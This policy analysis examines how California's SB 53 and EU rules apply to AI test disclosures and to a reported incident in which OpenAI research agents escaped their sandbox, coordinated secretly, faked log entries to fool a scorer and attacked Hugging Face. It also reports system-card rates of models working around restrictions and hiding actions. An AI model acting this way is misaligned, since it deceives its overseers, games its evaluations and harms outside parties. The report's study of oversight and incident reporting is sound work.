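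The company can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can therefore see that something was removed, but the company doesn't have to flag information that it never included in the report.

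SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, and it bars large developers from misleading the public about compliance with their frameworks. Neither ban applies if a company says nothing, or if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A company could break the law by claiming that its safeguards have eliminated the risk of its models evading control when its latest internal tests show the opposite, even if the tested model never goes on sale.

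### What OpenAI published about Astra

SB 53 lets a company meet the reporting duty through a system card, and the GPT-6 Astra card contains far more than the law requires. In it, OpenAI compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of deception, disobedience and carelessness. The table below shows some of the results, and its first three rows come from tests at the highest reasoning effort setting.

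| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a second model's refusal to allow a command | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted, off-limits target during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, without extra instructions on when to ask | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data labels in Apollo's test | 36% | 0.17% |
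| Showed in its reasoning that it suspected a test, in simulated coding tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Very little of this disclosure is clearly compulsory in California. An attack on off-limits computers and evidence that a model conceals its actions could both be relevant to catastrophic cyber risk. OpenAI would have a stronger argument that it need not report how often Astra retries a blocked office task, because those retries are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale of 50 deaths. What OpenAI must disclose also depends partly on its own framework, because the law requires summaries of the assessments that the framework provides for.

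The card also contains reasons to doubt its favourable results. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Given these rates and the short time it had, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned. A company trying to disclose as little as possible could have listed Apollo as an outside evaluator and left this conclusion out of its summary.

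The UK's AI Security Institute found more serious conduct. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked simulated outside targets. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to win the developers' trust. When the institute stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the institute could not tell how well the results would apply to real systems.

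OpenAI changed the card after publishing it on 3 September. On 9 September it added that a lack of failures in its tests does not mean the model is reliable elsewhere, and on 22 September it replaced health scores that a configuration error had distorted. These changes made the card more accurate, but anyone who had relied on the original version would benefit only if they noticed them.

How much companies publish varies widely. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores developers out of 100, the average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about training data, computing power, and how their models are used and with what effects. The index scores companies on what they publish without checking whether the results are right, so a high score is better evidence of openness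 than of accuracy. It also covers only their flagship models, which leaves out a model like GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Outsiders can at least compare one published document with another. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's framework with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute. The framework requires safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden capabilities when a model reaches "high" cyber risk. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high", but the Midas Project said the company appeared to have released it without the safeguards.

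OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. If OpenAI's explanation changed the rule instead of clarifying it, SB 53 required the company to publish the modified framework with a justification within 30 days.

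Both sides could argue about the wording from public documents, but whether the model had long-range autonomy was harder to settle. OpenAI said that indirect tests and its own experts' judgement showed it did not, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. Without the test records or access to the model, the Midas Project could cast doubt on OpenAI's conclusion but could not disprove it.

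The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. A private group can therefore point to a possible breach, but it cannot use SB 53 to make OpenAI hand over its tests.

The shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had no transparency report, so an outside group could check OpenAI's framework only against what the company's staff told journalists.

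### A public record of models that passed

If companies report only on the models they release, those models can also look better than they are. For example, a company might train five versions of a model, each of which deceives its user in 5% of conversations. It tests each version on 100 conversations and will release a version only if it finds at most two deceptions. Each version has about a 12% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one of the five passes is about 47%.

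If the third version passes with two deceptions, the company can truthfully publish a rate of 2%. A reader who knew that the first two versions had failed with five and six would suspect that the real rate was higher. To correct for this, the company would have to disclose how many versions it tested and their results, or retest the chosen version on fresh conversations. SB 53 does not expressly require either.

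Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose GPT-6 Astra in this way. But Astra's card showed a clear improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, and the next version reportedly became more deceptive again. Anyone reading only the published cards would have seen the improvement but not the reversal.

Companies can reasonably argue for keeping failed tests out of public reports. Developers produce many experimental versions, most of which outsiders will never use, and having to publish every bad result might discourage early testing. That argument is weaker for a confidential report to a regulator. It is also weaker for a model that was about to be released, because the company will probably reuse its base model and training methods.

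### Where the shelved model's results could have gone

The following table sets out the channels for each model's test results, apart from incident reports.

| Channel | Recipient | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Authorities, on request | Evaluation results required | Required only if it counts as part of a model already on the market |
| EU Model Report | AI Office, in confidence | Due at release | Not due |
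| EU information request | Commission | Available | Open to legal dispute |
| SB 53 transparency report | Public | Summary due at release | Not due |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Due if OpenAI assessed catastrophic risk from internal use | Due on the same condition |
| Voluntary disclosure | Public | Most of the system card's behavioural tests | Interview with a newspaper |

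The internal-use summary is the best candidate because it does not depend on a release. A large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* provides a secure portal for these submissions. The office must restrict access to staff who need the information, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request.

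OpenAI probably had something to summarise. Its GPT-6 Astra card describes new alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it, and a period of restricted use before wider access within the company. If GPT-6.1 Astra went through the same process, its tendency to exceed its authority would be directly relevant to the risks of using it on OpenAI's own systems.

The office might still not receive the results. If OpenAI only tested the model, it may not have assessed internal use. The company could also decide that the model's misreporting of its work and use of tools without permission did not amount to catastrophic risk, and assess them only as product quality problems. Even if it included them, "deception increased in internal tests" might be an acceptable summary. SB 53 gives the office no express power to demand the transcripts or run the model.

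An employee who thought the summary too thin could go to the attorney general. SB 53 protects employees who do so if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Someone who knew only that a model had failed its tests and that OpenAI had cancelled the release would have trouble showing either. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, as Mätzler notes, and a tip about GPT-6.1 Astra could at least help the Commission work out which results to request.

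## California's incident-reporting law and the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, whether or not they have released the model involved. The first serious test of this duty came in July 2026. AI agents at OpenAI, which are language models that use software tools to carry out a series of steps on their own, left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. California's emergency office concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

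### From the first messages to the disclosure

Most of the known dates come from OpenAI's August technical report. In May, agents that could not finish their training tasks started leaving messages for one another in a software service they shared. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a test of hacking ability and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the shared service had failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, added restrictions and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

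Agents reached the internet again the next day. They were looking for the answers to their test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's platform.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system and said the company had told law enforcement, but Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the attack. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to notice strange activity inside its own network. The two companies compared evidence on 20 July, and OpenAI realised that the intruders were probably its own agents. It disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

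OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### Four kinds of incident

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authority, and this causes death or bodily injury.
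- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

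A developer must report an incident to Cal OES, the state's emergency office, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define such incidents identically, so the same problems of interpretation will arise there, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

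Every kind of incident on the list except deception requires serious, actual harm. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents for a time, but nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign of catastrophic damage. The Legislature chose this limit, using amendments to narrow some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the committee's analysis. A press release from the office of State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had described the duty more broadly, as covering major cyberattacks and loss of control of a model.

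### Applying the deception test

OpenAI therefore had to report the attack only if it met every part of the deception test. Arnold and Llerena applied the test to the attack in July, when little was publicly known about it. OpenAI and outside investigators published much more in late August.

**Deception.** In July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, or might simply have used every means available. The law also requires the deception to be aimed at the developer. OpenAI's first account (2026) mentioned stolen credentials, but the agents used those to get into Hugging Face, so any deception there was aimed at Hugging Face, not OpenAI.

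The August findings make deception easier to argue. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the research nonprofit METR found agents leaving secret messages for one another and faking parts of their own activity logs. The faked logs are stronger evidence of deception than the messages, because two agents can exchange notes without misleading anyone, while a false log misstates what an agent did and its most likely reader works for the developer. OpenAI might reply that an agent filled in a log wrongly for a reason other than deceiving anyone, such as satisfying an automatic check. Whether that would still count as a "deceptive technique" depends on whether a court looks only at the agent's conduct or also requires something like intent.

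**Subversion of controls or monitoring.** Arnold and Llerena treat this together with deception, but it raises a separate problem. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet". However, SB 53 covers a model that uses deception to subvert controls, and an agent that escapes through a software flaw has not necessarily deceived anybody. The faked logs could supply the link between deception and subversion, because a false log can defeat monitoring even if it played no part in the escape. That would depend on which entries were false and whether anyone at OpenAI relied on them.

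The law has an exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and the text supports them. The exclusion would apply if, for example, a model hid a file from its overseers in a test of whether it would do so. OpenAI was instead measuring how well its models could hack a prepared target, and it did not intend them to attack a real company. The chronology published in August further weakens the case for applying the exclusion, because the agents sent their first messages during training, not during an evaluation.

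Arnold and Llerena consider materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest requirement to satisfy. They think an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries is far from the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that SB 53 treats as catastrophic.

There is a reasonable argument on the other side. The deception need only "demonstrate" a greater risk, so no catastrophe has to have happened. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the acts that the law's definition links to catastrophe. OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" and wrote that it showed abilities seen in tests carrying over to real systems. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined in, which makes a larger attack easier to imagine.

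OpenAI could answer that it already knew its models were good at hacking, so the attack exposed a risk without increasing it. It could add that it has since shut down the research model mainly responsible. Both arguments are possible because the wording of the test sets no baseline for "increased".

The case for a duty to report is therefore stronger than it was in July, mainly because of the logs. But the evidence about deception is much weaker as evidence of a risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage, and OpenAI would have to file a report only if every part of the test were met.

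### The hearing on 10 August

Before the August findings came out, privacy committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked at a joint hearing of two Assembly committees whether any reports had arrived through the state's new portal. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) is a transcript of the hearing.

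Snow did not specify which threshold he meant. Bauer-Kahan then listed several, including the spending threshold, injury or death to 50 people, and $1 billion in damage. Neither mentioned deception. The hearing's background paper, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also omits it, describing reportable incidents as those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The office may have applied the deception test privately, but nothing in the exchange shows that it did.

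OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, was less definite than the regulator. He told the committees that terms such as "loss of control" have both technical and legal meanings, and that he could not give a legal classification until the company had finished investigating. Snow acknowledged that everything the state knew about these incidents came from voluntary disclosure. His staff had since briefed developers on their duties under SB 53, and the office was still evaluating the thresholds.

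Bauer-Kahan thought the state would probably learn more from the report OpenAI had promised to publish than from anything SB 53 required. She objected that a cyberattack could be very harmful without causing $1 billion in damage, and said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

The office's view may not be final. Mission Local reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, has announced an investigation into the attack.

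### Proving deception before an investigation

A developer that has just discovered a strange event rarely knows whether a model deceived anyone. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so if the attack was reportable, the 15 days to report it ended on 4 August. On 10 August, Lindsay told the committees that outside specialists were still helping the company review billions of agent actions. The faked logs became public only in late August.

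According to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer that learns more after its initial report may file an amended one. But it has to file the initial report only for an incident that qualifies, and the law does not list suspicion of deception as enough. Arnold and Llerena object that this test for reporting requires a developer to already have the information that a report is meant to produce.

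A deeper problem is that the test works worst when a model's deception succeeds. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's file and writes in its log that the customer asked it to. If a supervisor notices that the entry is false, the developer has an act of deception to consider reporting. If nobody notices, the incident looks to the developer like an ordinary deletion that the customer requested.

A trigger based on an outward event, such as an agent entering a computer system without permission, would be less affected by this problem because someone else may see the event, as Hugging Face did. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, although Cal OES has to review only developers' reports. But on 16 July neither company could have written a full report alone. Hugging Face knew about the attack but not whose model was behind it, and OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but not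 that they had attacked Hugging Face.

Even a mandatory report would have been short. It must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July already covered most of this. One exception was the date of the attack, which neither company had disclosed three days later, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

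Arnold and Llerena list what a useful report would add, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI had already seen unauthorised internet access in May and a takeover of its own software by 5 July, but an official reading a four-item report about the attack would not have learned about either incident.

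The public would not have seen the report either, because SB 53 exempts it from the state's public-records law. Cal OES may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 2027 it must also produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined.

### The European duty

The EU's rules depend less on what a model was trying to do. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines such incidents mainly by harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, so a provider could dispute whether an attack like this one qualifies.

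The Code of Practice requires signatories such as OpenAI to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that their model was involved. A company must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the breach. On that timetable, OpenAI's report would have been due by 25 July, ten days before the Californian deadline, with no need to establish deception.

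OpenAI could still dispute whether the duty applied, because the research model that did most of the damage was never on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was also involved. Henna Virkkunen's remark that the companies had reported incidents suggests that the Commission received some report, but it does not establish whether OpenAI reported this attack within five days.

### How wide the duty should be

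Cal OES defends the law's narrow scope. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for ordinary break-ins, which other rules cover. CNA notes in an explainer of 16 September that all 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, and that publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. An office that received every security alert from every AI company might also miss the important ones.

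Those other rules, though, were written to protect people whose data leaks and investors who may lose money. As CNA points out, a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked, no consumer was harmed and investors are unaffected.

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. That would include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in hacking or biology, and failures of a company's safeguards. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. They argue that a broad reporting requirement is reasonable when the report is brief, and that the law can reserve longer reports for more serious cases. A developer dealing with an emergency could send a simple notice and supply the details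 later.

OpenAI's chronology gives a rough idea of how much difference a wider trigger would have made. The table assumes that SB 53's 15-day reporting period started each time staff noticed something.

| What OpenAI staff noticed | Date | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | About 26 May | About 10 June |
| An alert that they traced to a hacking test | 27 June | 12 July |
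| Agents in control of an internal service | 5 July | 20 July |
| A link to the attack on Hugging Face | 20 July | 4 August |

A rule covering unauthorised internet access would have produced a report a month before the attack, while one covering only the takeover of internal systems would have produced a report a week after the attack ended. Which event triggers a report therefore matters about as much as the length of the deadline.

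A report in June might not have prevented anything, since the reporting provisions do not let Cal OES halt a company's tests. The duty to report could have helped more inside OpenAI. The company says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. If someone had been required to decide by 10 June whether to notify the state, the matter would probably have reached a lawyer or a senior manager first.

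Arnold and Llerena recognise that a wider duty also gives companies a reason to assess risks less, because they must report whatever they find. The developer of the benefits chatbot, who never tested it in Polish, is a similar example. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports so that companies aren't punished for looking for problems.

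### Proposals to change the law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI wants companies to be required to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

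Even under a wider reporting rule, a company could report only what it had noticed. Monitoring would address that weakness, but it would cost far more than a four-item report. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the expense could form a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the safeguards might be needed anyway. OpenAI itself had warned a year earlier that early-stage companies could not absorb the costs of regulation as easily as large ones.

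At the hearing, Anthropic pointed to a different gap in the law. After OpenAI's disclosure, the company had searched its own test records and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, and asked whether the computing threshold was still right. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require them to.

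Wiener told KQED in July that SB 53 was strong but acknowledged that the work was not finished. In September he told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give people a false sense of security.

Newsom's office responds that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The law provides for the state's technology department to recommend changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department could therefore recommend Guru's change to the computing threshold. The annual recommendations don't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so widening it would probably take a new bill. Arnold and Llerena would prefer to let an agency adjust that definition by regulation, since nobody can predict which kinds of event will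 matter in a few years.

Congress was also considering proposals in September. CNA describes a bill that would make companies report dangerous behaviour, including attempts to evade human oversight. Another proposal would require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and let the commerce secretary demand evidence that they had. A federal reporting rule could eventually replace California's, because SB 53 allows Cal OES to accept compliance with a federal standard instead. That standard would have to be substantially equivalent to SB 53 or stricter, but an equivalent standard could still miss conduct like that of OpenAI's agents, which did not trigger SB 53.

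## Outside investigators at OpenAI, and the new audit laws

California's officials learned about the Hugging Face attack from what the companies chose to publish, and at first OpenAI published little. Fortune reported that on 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating. A week later OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records. The researchers produced much of the evidence about the agents' behaviour that became public in August.

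Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Both organisations study the risks of AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out their findings and the terms of their access.

### Seven questions and 18 days

The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misconduct.

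OpenAI also set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July. It told the researchers that 26 June was the first time a model had gained administrator control of the shared software service, but they had no mandate to check this. Almost every record they read dated from 7 July or later. The 18 days left out the agents' first messages in May and the break-in at OpenAI's own research systems that continued until 19 July.

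Several subjects were off limits whatever the date:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security breach extended
- how well OpenAI had investigated, and whether its planned fixes would work.

METR had argued for a broader inquiry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wanted investigators to trace misconduct to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. It accepted that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

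OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers kept the right to describe the terms of their access and to state on the cover whether OpenAI had made any important removals that the text did not mention. They wrote that it had not. Their private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version, so they paraphrased some of the rest.

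### What each visit added

The researchers started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and was often millions of tokens long. The researchers asked for more and received about 200 additional transcripts, along with 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. The full set of entries arrived late on the last day of the first visit.

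On the second visit, the investigators checked whether the transcripts were complete. They drew a random sample of messages from the board, picked out the 15 that concerned the attack, and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only three of the 15. OpenAI searched harder and found six, and its larger check suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

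OpenAI then invited the researchers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The researchers already had some of these. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and attributed six more to a likely author. They could do this only because they had two separate records to compare. An auditor with only the transcripts could not have known that most of the activity was missing.

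The third visit also changed the findings. An earlier search for deception had missed the agents' false log entries. The researchers confirmed these entries only on 15 and 16 August, after the Assembly hearing.

Nobody could read so many long transcripts in six days, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One did not say explicitly that a disguised attack on Hugging Face's code was malicious. The researchers did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They checked passages by hand where they could, so their quoted examples are stronger evidence than their counts.

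### Messages, motives and false entries

About 1,200 agents used the main message board in the days the researchers studied, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant them to work alone, but they divided up tasks, set up personal mailboxes and eventually signed messages cryptographically to stop impersonation. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others.

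The agents' motive was less obvious than it first appeared. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program in a specified way and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks soon worked out how to calculate the proof without breaking in. But they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the proof another way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

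The agents therefore wanted to find out how the scorer worked, and they hoped that Hugging Face held clues. The researchers used an AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30%. The two motives often overlapped, and Wijk and colleagues did not check these classifications in detail.

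The same mistaken belief explains the false log entries. Agents developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one trial, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST". The researchers found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of these entries were small, obvious tests, though a more skilful forgery would have been harder to detect.

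In the cases the researchers saw, agents discussed falsifying transcripts as a way to fool the scorer, not people. This would help OpenAI argue that the false entries were not deception under SB 53. But the agents sometimes misled people at Hugging Face, for instance by describing a malicious change to its code as temporary diagnostics.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The researchers found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

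### The first account and the August reports

The table compares what OpenAI published between 21 and 29 July with what it and the outside researchers published on 26 August.

| Subject | OpenAI's first account, with updates | August reports |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the attack | To obtain test solutions | Mainly to learn about the scorer, according to the outside researchers |
| Number of agents | Not given | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 in the attack |
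| Contact between agents | Not mentioned | More than 70,000 messages and files |
| False log entries | Not mentioned | Found in about 7% of the transcripts examined |
| Main model | An internal research prototype, more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol | A research model trained for persistence and teamwork, which powered about 95% of the agents |
| Activity before July | Not mentioned | First message on 12 May, internet access by 26 May |
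| Detection | OpenAI's security team found the activity | An alert on 27 June did not stop the test, and staff made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

OpenAI called its first account preliminary, and some of the gaps probably reflect what it did not yet know. The August accounts also differ in emphasis. OpenAI still says the search for solutions was a main cause of the attack, but adds that many agents kept going because of what they believed about the scorer.

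Outside access contributed most to the first four rows of the table. The researchers counted the messages, questioned the simple explanation about stolen answers and found the false entries. The last two rows rely on OpenAI's own statements. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had agreed not to assess the company's investigation. CrowdStrike, a security company, validated key findings, but OpenAI lists it among the experts retained to assist its lawyers.

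Outsiders have therefore checked what the agents did much more thoroughly than what OpenAI's staff knew. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but hardly discussed the company's organisational failures. He wanted to know what OpenAI knew and when, since it had carried on as usual after the early warnings. The California attorney general, who is investigating, could still find out.

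### Who could require an investigation

OpenAI could have refused to let the researchers in. SB 53 does not require a company to hire an outside auditor, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits of the leading companies' safety practices. The European Commission has the power to evaluate models, but that power may not cover a model that was never sold. Members of Congress have demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", according to Mission Local.

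Illinois has gone further than California. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the state's SB 315 as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. The annual audits begin in 2028.

How much such an audit reveals depends on whether the auditor tests the models or only checks whether the company followed its own policies. A thorough audit would do both. At OpenAI, an auditor checking policies might have asked why staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June, and whether the company's procedures allowed it. The METR and Redwood researchers had agreed not to examine that kind of question. But a policy check would probably not have uncovered the false log entries, which the researchers found only by searching the transcripts.

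The attack ended on 13 July, 62 days after the first message on 12 May. An auditor who arrived on a random day of the year would have had about a 17% chance of arriving within that period. A later visit could still uncover the messages if the company had kept them and the auditor knew to ask. Annual audits are therefore better suited to finding weak procedures than to stopping an incident under way.

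In California, the 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Certification gives companies a reason to invite scrutiny, and enrolment helps clients and officials see who is doing the auditing. Neither bill would have given investigators the right to enter a company without its consent.

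In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company instead of visiting after something goes wrong. Both also signed a voluntary White House accord that covers outside auditors. An embedded evaluator with access to training records might have seen the agents' messages in May. But a company that grants access voluntarily can also limit it, as OpenAI did when it set the dates and subjects of the METR and Redwood investigation.

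The legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois safety laws asked the leading companies on 4 September to negotiate a joint framework for pacing AI development, with third parties to verify that each company kept to it, according to KTVU. They presented this as a stopgap because they expected the technology to move faster than governments. Companies would still have to agree on what the verifiers could see.

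*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers how California should put SB 53 into practice. Scott Singer, its lead writer, and his colleagues describe the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies can verify the companies' claims. They call SB 53 a first step and recommend that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

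The second half of that bargain is currently weak because Cal OES has no express power to demand transcripts or run a model. A stronger pool of outside evaluators would help only if companies had to give them access or had a good reason to.

### Secrecy, security, cost and independence

Companies have legitimate secrets to protect. OpenAI removed details of how it had trained and used the main research model from the public version of the report, saying they were its intellectual property. But the researchers still read over a thousand transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted. This shows that secrecy is a better argument for limiting publication than for refusing inspection. The weakness of the arrangement is that OpenAI decided what counted as secret. A law could let a regulator read the unedited report and settle disputes.

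Security is a stronger reason for caution, because the transcripts described working attacks and the agents had shared stolen credentials. Having the researchers work on OpenAI's premises reduced the risk of a leak, but it also made their report less certain, because after they left they could not confirm whether one agent had run an experiment it had agreed to run. An auditor with continued secure access to the records could have checked.

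The outside researchers used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied free. That is 0.08% of SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. The $400,000 excludes their salaries and the time of the nine OpenAI researchers they interviewed in depth, and it covers one incident, not a year's work. An audit of the whole company would cost considerably more. A revenue threshold like SB 53's would spare small developers that expense.

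The hardest problem is independence. METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from the free computing, but its work depends on good relations with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of their judgements during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked.

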